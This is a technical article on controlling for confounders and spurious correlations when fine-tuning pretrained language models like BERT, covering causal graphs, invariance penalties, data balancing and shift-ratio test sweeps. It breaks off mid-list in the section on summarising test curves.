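# Confounder-based debiasing of pretrained language models during fine-tuning

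## How a spurious feature acts as a confounder in fine-tuning

Confounder-based debiasing is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models on labelled text in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the correct label. For instance, a sentiment classifier trained on reviews from two websites may learn to treat one site's name as a sign of praise because most of the reviews collected from that site were favourable. The methods treat the irrelevant feature, or whatever causes it, as a confounder and control for it, as social scientists do. This is meant to produce a classifier that still works when most of the reviews from that site are unfavourable.

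The models are pretrained transformers. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word or word fragment of a text as a vector. Each layer updates every vector using the others, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Pretraining sets the network's weights using large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and researchers in this area still use heavily, learned mainly by filling in missing words.

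Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller labelled set for one task. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a typical recipe in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*. They feed the vector that BERT computes for a marker at the start of each text to a single linear layer that scores the possible labels, and train that layer together with all of BERT's weights. They sample 5,000 labelled reviews per class, hold back a fifth for validation and make ten passes over the rest.

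Standard fine-tuning, which papers also call empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), looks for the weights that minimise the average loss

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a text, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the model's prediction and ℓ a penalty that grows as the prediction departs from the label. Nothing in the sum separates a clue that will last from one that will not.

A correlation between a feature and a label is spurious if changing the feature would not change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels. Other reviewers might easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" therefore leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips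 it. Eisenstein also shows that word counts are not enough to identify spurious correlations. Almost every word correlates with the label to some degree, and a word can matter without correlating at all. For example, if half of all reviews negate their verb, "delicious" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. He concludes that someone who knows the domain has to specify which correlations are spurious.

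### The shortcut in numbers

In this example, a training set contains 10,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. Each review has a source tag naming one of two websites, and the tag counts as positive if it names the site with mostly favourable reviews. The tag agrees with the label 90% of the time. The review's wording is a second clue, which is right 80% of the time and is independent of the tag given the label. The last column of the table shows how the same combinations of tag and wording change when the tag agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

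| Text clue | Source tag | Positive reviews in training | Negative reviews in training | Share positive in training | Share positive after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 3,600 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Positive | Negative | 400 | 900 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Negative | Positive | 900 | 400 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Negative | Negative | 100 | 3,600 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The rows where the wording and the tag disagree determine which clue the best predictor follows. Positive wording appears with a negative tag in 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 400 positive reviews and 5,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 900 negative ones, so P(positive | positive text, negative tag) = 400/1,300, or 0.31. The best guess is therefore "negative", which matches the tag. For negative wording with a positive tag, the probability is 0.69, so the best guess is "positive", which again matches the tag. The best predictor on the training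 data thus follows the tag in every row and scores 90%, while a predictor that uses only the wording scores 80%. After the reversal, the first scores 10% and the second still scores 80%.

A validation set split off from the same 10,000 reviews would not reveal the problem, since the tag is as useful there as in training. Researchers call such data in-distribution, and call test data drawn differently out-of-distribution (OOD).

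When the tag and the wording point to different labels, the best predictor follows the tag because it is more reliable. The wording multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 4 (80 to 20), while the tag multiplies them by 9 (90 to 10). If the wording were right 95% of the time, the best predictor would follow the wording in every conflict, and the tag would change only the predictor's confidence.

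In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing, while the digit's shape matched it 75% of the time. A network trained to minimise average loss had 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in testing. One that saw only grey images scored 73.0% in testing. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the task to two bits and solved it exactly. The predictor that does best in training follows colour and is wrong 90% of the time in testing. It is also confident in its errors, with a squared loss of 0.985 in testing, against 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

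Text classifiers do much the same, though less completely. Yu and colleagues inserted tags naming Amazon or Yelp into reviews so that source and label agreed 90% of the time in training. Standard fine-tuning of BERT reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, close to accuracy on balanced data like this) of 91.4 when tested at 90% agreement, 64.8 at 50% and 37.8 at 10%. Freezing BERT and training only the linear layer gave 87.8, 51.5 and 15.3, close to what a classifier would score by using the tag alone. Full fine-tuning therefore makes some use of the reviews' wording, but its score still fell by more than 50 points between 90% and 10% agreement. The tags were conspicuous and repeated several times after common words, so the experiment is better evidence that the failure can happen than of how large it is in ordinary data.

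### When the honest clue is perfect

A model can still rely on the tag when the wording settles the label every time, even though it could reach zero loss without the tag. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input features. One feature gave the label perfectly, and another, on a scale ten times larger, agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model fitted all its training data but scored below 40% when that agreement was reversed, and it was still below chance after 50,000 passes over the data.

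Puli and colleagues explain the model's reliance on the shortcut in terms of the margin, the amount by which an example falls on the right side of the decision boundary. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient training on the usual log-loss tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least one. A shortcut feature with large values needs only a small weight to get most examples right. The model then handles the exceptions by memorising their random noise, which doesn't help on new data. The proof assumes that the shortcut is large in scale and the exceptions are few. The extent to which a pretrained transformer meets those conditions has to be tested empirically, although Puli and colleagues also observed the effect in neural networks.

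Other theoretical work also suggests that a spurious feature hinders learning of the real one. A lemma in *Complexity Matters* (2024) shows that once a network has learned the spurious feature, the gradient for learning the real one is multiplied by 4λ(1−λ), where λ is how often the two features agree. At 90% agreement this factor is 0.36, so the network would learn the real feature at about a third of the normal pace. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small two-layer network in which the spurious feature eventually suppresses the real one completely.

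### From the tag to the confounder

A confounder is a common cause of the text and the label, which makes them correlate beyond any effect of one on the other. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, it appears as X ← Z → Y, where X is the text, Y is the label and Z is the confounder. In the review example, Z is the website, which affects the text through its name and vocabulary and affects the label because satisfied customers gather on one site and angry ones on the other. Yu and colleagues imagine pooling Amazon reviews that are 80% positive with Yelp reviews that are 80% negative. The pooled set has equal numbers of each label, so checking the label counts alone would not reveal the confounding.

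Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, use regression to show how omitting a confounder biases a model. Suppose the label y equals β₀ + β₁x + β₂z plus noise, where x is a text feature and z is a confounder that varies with x as z = δ₀ + δ₁x plus noise. If the model omits z, the fitted coefficient on x becomes β₁ + β₂δ₁. The extra term β₂δ₁, called the omitted variable bias, is the product of the confounder's association with the label and its association with the text. In their example, a classifier predicts from tweets whether someone smokes, and 90% of the women in the training sample smoke, compared with 50% of the men. Words that women use more often therefore get positive weights, which are wrong if only 10% of the women in later data smoke.

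The bias does little harm to accuracy while the confounder's relation to the label stays the same. Landeiro and Culotta use the term confounding shift for cases where P(Y|Z) differs between training and test. In the review example, P(positive | positive tag) drops from 0.9 to 0.1. They expect such shifts because labelling is expensive, so training sets are small and contain accidental correlations, and because relations change over time, as when a topic on social media passes from one political camp to the other. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) studies a medical case where Z is the institution that a clinical note comes from.

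Controlling for a confounder requires distinguishing between observing a feature and setting it. When a review with positive wording is observed with a negative tag, the probability that its label is positive is only 0.31, because most reviews from that site are negative. Pasting a negative tag onto such a review doesn't change the customer's opinion, so the probability stays at 0.80, the reliability of the wording alone. Judea Pearl's notation do(x) represents this second operation, which sets x by intervention and deletes the arrows that lead into it.

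For a hidden confounder U, Yu and colleagues write the ordinary prediction as a sum over its values, and the two quantities then differ in a single term:

p(y|x) = Σᵤ p(y|u,x) p(u|x)

p(y|do(x)) = Σᵤ p(y|u,x) p(u)

They assume that a new environment alters only how U influences the text, so the second factor, p(u|x), changes between training and testing while the first, p(y|u,x), stays the same. Because p(y|x) combines both factors, a predictor that has learned it still relies on the old p(u|x). In the review example, u is whether the customer was satisfied. Satisfaction determines the label, affects the wording and, during the training period, made customers more likely to use one website than the other. Later, satisfied customers favor the other website. They still produce positive labels, but for a review with positive wording and a negative tag, the probability that the customer was satisfied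 has risen from 0.31 to 0.97, while the classifier still uses 0.31.

Replacing p(u|x) with p(u) is a cautious default when nobody knows what p(u|x) will be, as Yu and colleagues argue, but it can discard too much information. If satisfaction alone determines the label, intervening on the whole text, including its wording, makes both labels equally likely for every text, so the useful intervention is on the tag alone. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that do(x) may be ill-posed for raw text and apply it to learned representations instead.

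Landeiro and Culotta place the change in the other arrow, from Z to Y, so the first factor, p(y|z,x), changes too. If z is the website and the tag reveals it, p(z|x) stays fixed and the whole change from 0.31 to 0.97 comes from p(y|z,x). Both accounts predict the same collapse in accuracy, but they differ on which quantities a practitioner can safely carry over from the training data. The practitioner therefore has to settle the graph before choosing a method, especially because in some tasks the label causes the text and the right controls are different.

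### Two meanings of debiasing

"Debiasing" more often refers to removing social stereotypes from a model, which is a different aim from controlling for a confounder. Landeiro and Culotta state that their aim is robustness, not fairness. They also note that most fairness methods assume the protected attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, is known when the model makes a prediction, whereas they observe the confounder only in training.

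The goals of correcting for confounders and making a model fair overlap when the spurious variable is itself a social attribute, as gender is in the smoking example. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) accordingly lists test sets for gender bias and for sexist or abusive tweets alongside ones for annotation artefacts. Outside that overlap, achieving one goal does not achieve the other. A classifier that learns to ignore website names is no fairer to anyone. If a bank's loan officers discriminated in the past and still do, there is no confounding shift to correct. A model trained on their past decisions will predict their next ones well, and the objection to it is moral.

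### The order of the decisions

Anyone who suspects a shortcut first has to decide whether it is worth removing. The tag-following predictor's accuracy equals the rate at which tag and label agree. Giving up the tag therefore lowers accuracy by ten points when agreement is 90%, makes no difference at 80%, and raises accuracy only below that. If agreement could plausibly fall below 80%, the next step is to name the variable and check whether the dataset records its value for each example. The researcher can then draw the causal graph and decide what to control for. The researcher should build the test before training any debiased model, using data in which the relationship between variable and label differs from training by a known amount, later called the shift ratio.

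The choice of method depends largely on whether the confounder was recorded. If it was, a practitioner can average predictions over its values, reweight or rewrite the training data, or train the main model alongside a bias-only model. If not, the practitioner can predict the missing values with a separate classifier, as *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) proposes, or modify the model's representations or the fine-tuning update. In either case, the practitioner still has to check whether the gain exceeds what a simpler method or a more favorable random seed would have given.

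## Deciding from the causal graph what to control for

How to handle a spurious variable Z depends on why it correlates with the label Y. Something else may cause both, the data collectors may have chosen examples in a way that links them, or Z may itself affect Y. The counts in a training set can be the same in all three cases, so a practitioner has to use knowledge of how the data arose to tell them apart.

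Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give examples of confounding and selection. In the first, book buyers write more cheerful reviews than clothes buyers and also mark more reviews as helpful, so cheerful reviews collect more helpful votes even if nobody votes for cheerfulness. The product type is a common cause of tone and votes, and the strength of the correlation will change with the mix of products. In the second, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, so horror looks like the better genre. This correlation between genre and quality will vanish when the model is used on unfiltered films.

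Enthusiasm may have a real effect on helpfulness votes if enthusiastic reviewers write at greater length and readers find the extra detail helpful. In that case, a model that ignores everything enthusiasm affects discards information that would have remained predictive. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge whether using such information is legitimate for the task.

### How controlling can create a correlation

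Suppose there are 200 horror films and 200 romantic comedies, and half of each are good, so genre doesn't predict quality. If a dataset includes every romantic comedy but only the good horror films, then all of its horror films are good, compared with half of its romantic comedies.

Inclusion in the dataset is a collider, a variable caused by two others (genre → inclusion ← quality). Conditioning on a collider means looking only at cases that share a value of it. Among those cases, its two causes can correlate even if they are unrelated in general. Conditioning on a common cause instead removes the correlation it creates between its effects.

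The label can also be a collider. In the next example, a shop sells books and clothes. To keep the table small, we assume that all its book reviews are cheerful, all its clothes reviews are grumpy, and half of each are detailed and half are short. A short clothes review has a 10% chance of being voted helpful. Detail adds 40 percentage points, and so does being about a book, because book buyers vote more.

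| Review | Voted helpful | Not voted helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful (book), detailed | 90 | 10 |
| Cheerful (book), short | 50 | 50 |
| Grumpy (clothes), detailed | 50 | 50 |
| Grumpy (clothes), short | 10 | 90 |

Tone and detail are unrelated over the whole set. But among the helpful reviews, 50 of the 60 grumpy ones are detailed (83%), compared with 90 of the 140 cheerful ones (64%). A grumpy review's product type didn't make it more likely to be rated helpful, so if it was rated helpful, it was probably detailed. An analyst who compares cheerful and grumpy reviews within each label, thinking that more control is safer, will find a link between tone and detail that exists only because the analysis controlled for the label.

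### Texts that cause labels and labels that cause texts

Whether the label is a collider depends on which came first, the text or the label. Helpfulness votes come after the review, so the text causes the label, which Veitch and colleagues call the causal direction. A star rating usually comes before the text, because the reviewer writes to explain an opinion they already have. They call prediction in that case anti-causal, since the model predicts the cause from its effect.

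The direction of the arrow between text and label is often debatable. Eisenstein points out that a writer may have had the label in mind, or an annotator may have chosen it after reading the text. Even for similar data, researchers disagree. Yu and colleagues draw the arrow from text to label for their Amazon and Yelp reviews, while Veitch and colleagues draw it from label to text for Amazon star ratings. A workable rule is to ask how the label was produced. A reviewer's own rating belongs with the opinion behind the text, while a paid annotator's later rating is an effect of the text.

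Nobody could list every property of a text that bears on a label, so Veitch and colleagues divide the text only by its causal links to Z and Y. They do not assume that anyone can observe the three parts separately:

- The stable part is whatever Z does not affect, such as the amount of detail in the shop example.
- The spurious part depends on Z but has no causal link to the label, such as cheerful adjectives that earn no votes.
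- The entangled part has causal links to both. In film reviews, with genre as Z and the rating as Y, the name "Adam Sandler" could belong here if he tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres.

The association between Z and Y is "purely spurious" if the stable part of the text and Z together carry all the information about the label that the text contains, so that the entangled part adds none.

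### Counterfactual invariance and its observable signs

Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases with zero probability. Veitch and colleagues prove that, when Z takes discrete values, a predictor has this property exactly when it depends on the stable part alone.

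No dataset contains both versions of a naturally written review, so nobody can check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy on ordinary data. Here ⊥ means "is independent of" and a vertical bar means "among examples with the same value of":

- If the label causes the text, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This holds whether Z and Y correlate through a common cause or through selection.
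- If the text causes the label, and Z and Y have a common cause but no selection has taken place, f(X) ⊥ Z.
- If the text causes the label, selection alone links Z and Y, and the association is purely spurious, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

The tagged reviews from two websites show why the label has to be held fixed when it causes the text. The wording matched the label in 80% of reviews, and the source tag matched it in 90%. Of the reviews with a positive tag, 74% have positive wording, compared with 26% of those with a negative tag. A classifier that reads only the wording therefore predicts "positive" far more often for one site, even though it ignores the tag. Among reviews with the same label, this difference disappears, because 80% of positive reviews have positive wording on both sites.

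In the shop example, the text causes the label, so the pattern is reversed. A classifier that uses only detail gives cheerful and grumpy reviews the same distribution of predictions overall, but different distributions within each label, because the label is a collider.

Selection changes the condition because it links Z to the label and, through the label, to everything in the text that causes the label. Holding the label fixed removes that link, but it would also link the stable and entangled parts, which is why the association has to be purely spurious. If the text causes the label and both a common cause and selection are present, the theorem gives no condition.

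When the goal is robustness, the causal graph determines whether to enforce f(X) ⊥ Z or f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Fairness researchers call these conditions demographic parity and equalised odds, respectively, and usually treat the choice between them as ethical.

A predictor can satisfy the right independence condition without being invariant. Suppose half the reviews from each site are long, and a classifier follows the source tag in long reviews and does the opposite in short ones. Its predictions are independent of the tag on average, yet changing the tag flips every prediction. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a non-constant yes-or-no predictor would change its output if Z changed. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and regard the conditions as the best that observational data allow. A practitioner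 who enforces one of them still has to test for invariance by editing Z in some texts and counting how many predictions change.

### What invariance buys on new data

Veitch and colleagues also ask when an invariant predictor will perform well on new data that has the same causal graph and label proportions as the training data, but a different common cause or selection rule. If the label causes the text, the best invariant predictor on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on the new data.

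When the text causes the label, the same result holds only if the association is purely spurious. If a common cause produced the association, the stable part of the text must also have an additive effect on the label. The shop example meets this requirement because detail adds 40 points for both books and clothes. If detail helped only book reviews, its value would depend on the share of books, and no predictor could learn the value for a new share from the old data.

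The best invariant predictor may not be the best predictor overall. Veitch and colleagues give an example where the text shows only whether Y and Z are both 1. When both are 1, the label is certain in every environment, but an invariant predictor cannot use this information. If the association is purely spurious and no value of Z fully determines the label, however, the invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance.

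### A penalty for each condition

To push a model towards the right condition during fine-tuning, Veitch and colleagues add a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty,

where cross-entropy is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let A and B be two sets of predictions, and let k be a similarity score that is 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

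MMD²(A, B) = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b).

If A and B have the same distribution, predictions are as similar across the sets as within them, and the terms cancel. For a binary Z, the marginal penalty is the MMD between the predictions for texts with Z = 0 and those for texts with Z = 1. The conditional penalty computes this MMD separately for texts with Y = 0 and texts with Y = 1 and adds the two. The marginal penalty enforces f(X) ⊥ Z, and the conditional penalty enforces f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Both require a recorded value of Z, or a proxy for it, for every training example, but not at test time.

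Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with λ between 0 and 128 and computed the penalty on each batch of 1,024 texts. The batch size matters because the conditional penalty splits each batch into four groups by Z and Y. When Z and Y agree in 30% of examples and both variables are balanced, each of the two rarer groups has about 150 texts in a batch of 1,024, but only about five in a batch of 32.

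MMD is one of several possible measures. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes CIRCE, a different measure of conditional dependence, and *DISCO* (2025) uses conditional distance correlation. Whichever measure is used, one still has to choose correctly what to condition on.

### What the wrong penalty does

Veitch and colleagues first tested the penalties on Amazon clothing reviews, with a high or low star rating as the label. They attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" and sampled the reviews so that suffix and label agreed 30% of the time. This left 13,315 training examples. They then swapped the suffixes in the test reviews and counted how often the predicted label changed.

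The rating causes the text here, so the conditional penalty is the one that matches the causal graph. It cut the changes in predictions to 1.4% with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The marginal penalty cut them to 2.8% at best, and the strengths that made predictions stable also made accuracy very low. A model can always satisfy a marginal penalty by predicting nearly the same thing for every text.

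In another experiment, Z was the review's sentiment, with the star rating as a proxy. The label caused by the text was based on helpfulness votes (58,393 training examples). The label that causes the text was whether the product was listed under "Clothing" (157,616 examples). Sentiment and label agreed 30% of the time in training. The invariance test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal graph made predictions less sensitive to this swap. The marginal penalty made the clothing classifier more sensitive to it than standard fine-tuning did.

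Veitch and colleagues also varied the agreement between sentiment and label in the test data. On the helpfulness task, standard fine-tuning did worse than chance when the agreement rose to 80%. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy under shift in both tasks, but it somewhat lowered accuracy on data like the training set. The reviews were natural, but the correlations were partly artificial. For the helpfulness task, they set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews to get the agreement they wanted.

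### Informative features that the label ignores

The conditions above restrict how a model may use Z, but they do not identify which features should count as Z. Correlation with the label cannot identify them either, as Eisenstein's pizza example showed. He quantifies the example with a small grammar that generates restaurant reviews. Praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while complaints about pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. A pizza review is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2, or 90% when α is 0.8.

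Changing the food does not change the label, but the food strongly predicts the label while α stays at 0.8. If α becomes −0.8 in another city, the same predictions are wrong 90% of the time.

Balancing the data sets α to zero, so the food no longer predicts the sentiment, but "delicious" still correlates with praise because it helps cause the sentiment. Eisenstein argues that how often people say things varies more between settings than what their words mean, so the correlation with "delicious" is much less likely to fail in a new setting. He recommends concentrating on features that correlate with the label even though, on a plausible causal model, changing them would not change the label.

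This test does not single out negation, even though negation is one of the best-known shortcuts in language data. Changing "was" to "wasn't" flips the sentiment of a review, just as changing "delicious" to "disappointing" does.

### Features that the task needs

The negation shortcut appears in natural language inference, a task where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the second sentences for MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, often contradicted the first sentence by negating it. Models therefore learn to answer "contradiction" when they see "not".

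In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) object to treating spurious features such as negation like irrelevant ones. They use two quantities from causal theory. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were replaced with something else. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one being studied. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, while negation is often necessary for a contradiction but far from sufficient.

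To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 examples and then labeled the new examples themselves. Estimated necessity was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for a "!!" they had added as an artificial shortcut. Twenty examples give only rough estimates, but the gap between 0 and 0.7 is large.

The distinction predicts which treatments work. Joshi and colleagues removed features from a fine-tuned model's representations by repeatedly finding a direction that predicted the feature and projecting it out. Removing "!!" did little harm, but removing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment, where the shortcut already hurt accuracy most. They also trained models on balanced data from one group of examples and tested them on another. Accuracy carried over between sentences with and without "!!",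 but models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, although overlap and label had been uncorrelated in training.

Veitch and colleagues had nevertheless treated negation in MNLI as a spurious variable. Their conditional penalty substantially raised accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve on standard fine-tuning. The two papers can be reconciled, because a perfect classifier always satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y: its prediction equals the label, so it cannot vary once the label is fixed. The conditional penalty therefore allows a model to use negation correctly, and raises the loss only when the model's errors differ between sentences with and without negation. The marginal penalty discourages correct predictions whenever negation and contradiction correlate, because even a perfect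 classifier then violates f(X) ⊥ Z.

### Why balancing the data first can backfire

Instead of adding a penalty, practitioners often drop or reweight examples until Z and Y are independent. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) prove that this does not necessarily delete the spurious link from the graph and leave the rest unchanged.

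The shop example shows how balancing fails. Weighting each review by P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z) makes tone and votes independent. Cheerful helpful reviews and grumpy unhelpful ones get a weight of 0.71 each, and the others get 1.67. Before weighting, half the reviews of each tone were detailed. After weighting, 40% of the cheerful reviews and 60% of the grumpy ones are detailed. Balancing has created a link between tone and detail, again because the label is a collider. A marginal penalty applied to these data would discourage the model from using detail, the only clue it should use.

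Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on four graphs. They used Amazon reviews with artificial suffixes for the graph where text causes label, and handwritten digits with coloured noise for the rest. The scores in the table are for models trained on balanced data and tested where Z and Y are uncorrelated. "Works" means the method should give a predictor that is stable under changes in the correlation and as accurate as a stable predictor can be.

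| Graph | Does balancing work? | Does the matching penalty work? | Accuracy after balancing | Worst-group accuracy after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes text or image, purely spurious | Yes | Yes (conditional) | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Text causes label, purely spurious | Stable, but loses accuracy | Yes (marginal, on unbalanced data) | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Label causes image, with a second spurious variable left uncontrolled | No | No | 64.7% | 55.5% |
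| Label causes image, with an entangled part | No | Yes (conditional) | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing clearly succeeded on the digits with a purely spurious association, where training on the unbalanced images had given 71.7% accuracy and 38.0% on the worst group. On the reviews, the balanced model's scores were low, and about the same with and without the shift. When Schrouff and colleagues applied the marginal penalty to the unbalanced reviews, medium to high strengths made accuracy nearly constant across test correlations. On balanced reviews, medium strengths made accuracy vary more, and it was lower overall.

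A second spurious variable is harder to deal with. Adding the conditional penalty for Z to the balanced digits reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, apparently because the model relied on the uncontrolled variable. In the entangled case, balancing fails because Z and Y are still dependent given the image, even though they are independent overall. The conditional penalty markedly raised worst-group accuracy in this case at medium strengths.

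### Whether intervening on a text makes sense

All of this reasoning relies on X(z), the text as it would have been with a different Z. When Z is a tag pasted into a review, a script can produce X(z) by editing the tag. X(z) is much less clear when Z is the website itself. A customer who had posted on Yelp instead of Amazon might have written for other readers, at another length, about other aspects of the purchase, so no single text counts as the same review from the other site. Interventions on a text's sentiment or an annotator's habits are even less well defined.

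Fawkes and Evans show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is exactly invariant only if Z does not affect any of its inputs. If the website influences everything about a review, even slightly, only a constant prediction is exactly invariant.

Yu and colleagues answer the objection for their own method by calling their graph an "identification scaffold rather than a literal data-generating graph for text". They use it to decide what the training objective should separate and average over. They rely on experiments to test whether the result is robust, and deliberately use test data that violate the idealised graph.

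This is a reasonable defence of using graphs for design, and the experiments of Veitch and colleagues support it. They used the graph to predict which penalty would do better, and the predictions were correct for ratings, product categories, helpfulness votes and MNLI. But if the graph is only a guide, a theorem that assumes it no longer guarantees anything about a particular fine-tuned model, and the case for that model depends on tests with changed correlations and edited texts.

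### Choosing the control

These results suggest an order of questions for any suspect feature:

1. Does changing the feature often change the correct label? If so, the task needs it, and the model should not become invariant to it. Editing a few dozen examples and relabelling them gives a rough answer. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this with counterfactuals written by language models, backed by an audit of the annotations.
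2. If the label survives the change, did it exist before the text? If it did, the predictions should be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
3. If the text came first, what links Z to the label? A common cause calls for independence from Z overall, without balancing the data first. Selection alone calls for independence within each label.
4. Does anything else correlate with both Z and the label? If so, controlling for Z alone may push the model towards the other variable.

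When customer reviews carry a source tag, changing the tag doesn't change the rating, and the customer's opinion comes before the text. The conditional penalty therefore fits, and so does balancing, provided that there is no other spurious variable and the tag doesn't affect how customers express their opinion. Neither method requires knowing whether satisfied customers chose one site or the data collectors oversampled them. Since the dataset records the site, back-door adjustment, which averages predictions over the sites, is another option. If the label is instead the number of helpful votes, the text comes before the label, so the marginal penalty on unbalanced data is the better choice, as long as the tag and the votes are linked by a common cause.

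The conditional penalty is appropriate when annotators habitually negate sentences to make contradictions, because they receive the label before writing. Datasets rarely record habits, so the practitioner needs a proxy, such as the annotator's identity or the presence of a negation word. Annotators may have several habits, so the question about other variables is important here. The penalty is not appropriate when annotators label comments that other people wrote and tend to mark a dialect as rude. The dialect then affects the recorded label, so the comments need relabelling because adjusting for a common cause won't correct the bias.

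The negation word is a different variable from the habit, even though the same "not" is evidence of both. Removing the word usually changes the correct answer, so neither the marginal penalty nor deleting negation from the representations is appropriate. The conditional penalty can correct the excess of negated contradictions that the habit produced while keeping the word's meaning, and so can giving more weight to rare combinations, such as entailments that contain "not". Joshi and colleagues caution that balancing may not be enough, since the model also needs enough examples of the rare constructions to learn them. Accuracy on those combinations is a better measure of success than whether predictions stay the same when "not" is deleted, because a good model's predictions should often change.

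## Setting up a test in which the correlation changes

A held-out split of the training data cannot expose a shortcut, so the practitioner needs a separate test where the correlation is weaker or reversed. The practitioner should build this test before training any model, because a reversed test consists mostly of examples where tag and label disagree, and these are rare. If the practitioner sets aside 2,000 of the 10,000 reviews in the running example, only about 200 of them disagree, which is enough for a test of 222 reviews at 10% agreement. If those reviews go into training instead, none will be left for the test. Someone who designs the test after seeing results can also easily end up choosing the shift that suits a favoured method.

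Researchers either resample their own data to set the correlation at a range of known strengths, or use a fixed challenge set that others built to make a particular shortcut fail.

### The controlled sweep

A sweep is a series of test sets that come from the same pool of examples but differ in P(Y|Z). Landeiro and Culotta measured the correlation as the difference between P(Y=1|Z=1) and P(Y=1|Z=0). Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, used the ratio instead:

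α = P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0).

This ratio, called the shift ratio (α), equals 1 when the label and confounder are uncorrelated. Swapping the two sources changes α to 1/α, so researchers plot scores against log α, where a correlation and its reverse are equally far from zero.

Ding and colleagues keep P(Y) and P(Z) the same in training and in every test set. Otherwise a lower score might only mean that positive examples had become rarer or that the harder source had become more common. With both held fixed, the shift ratio determines the whole mixture:

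P(Y=1|Z=0) = P(Y=1) / (1 − P(Z=1) + α P(Z=1)),

and P(Y=1|Z=1) is α times as large. The practitioner then samples the required number of examples from each of the four combinations of label and source. Some ratios are impossible. If 72% of examples are positive and the sources are equally common, α cannot exceed about 2.3, because at that point every example from one source is positive.

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) released software that automates this sampling for text classifiers with a binary label and a binary confounder. It draws the largest test sets that the data allow and keeps all texts about the same person in one split, so that a model cannot benefit from having seen a patient's other notes during training. In their experiments, the two labels are equally common, as are the two sources. They train at log₁₀ α = −0.6, where positive examples are about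 four times as common in one source as in the other, and test at values from −1 to 1.

In the running example, labels and tags are also balanced, so P(Y=1|Z=1) is the rate at which tag and label agree. The table shows the accuracy of three predictors across a sweep.

| Agreement | Shift ratio | Follows the tag | Uses only the wording | Always answers "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 9 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
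| 70% | 2.33 | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 10% | 80% | 50% |

### Summarising the curve

*When Prompts Interact* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarises such a curve with four measures. Let s(α) be the score at shift ratio α, s_ID the score at the training ratio, and a and b the largest and smallest ratios in the sweep.

- The OOD score is s(1/α_train), the score when the training correlation is exactly reversed.
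- The robustness slope is |β| in the fitted line s(α) = β₀ + β log α.
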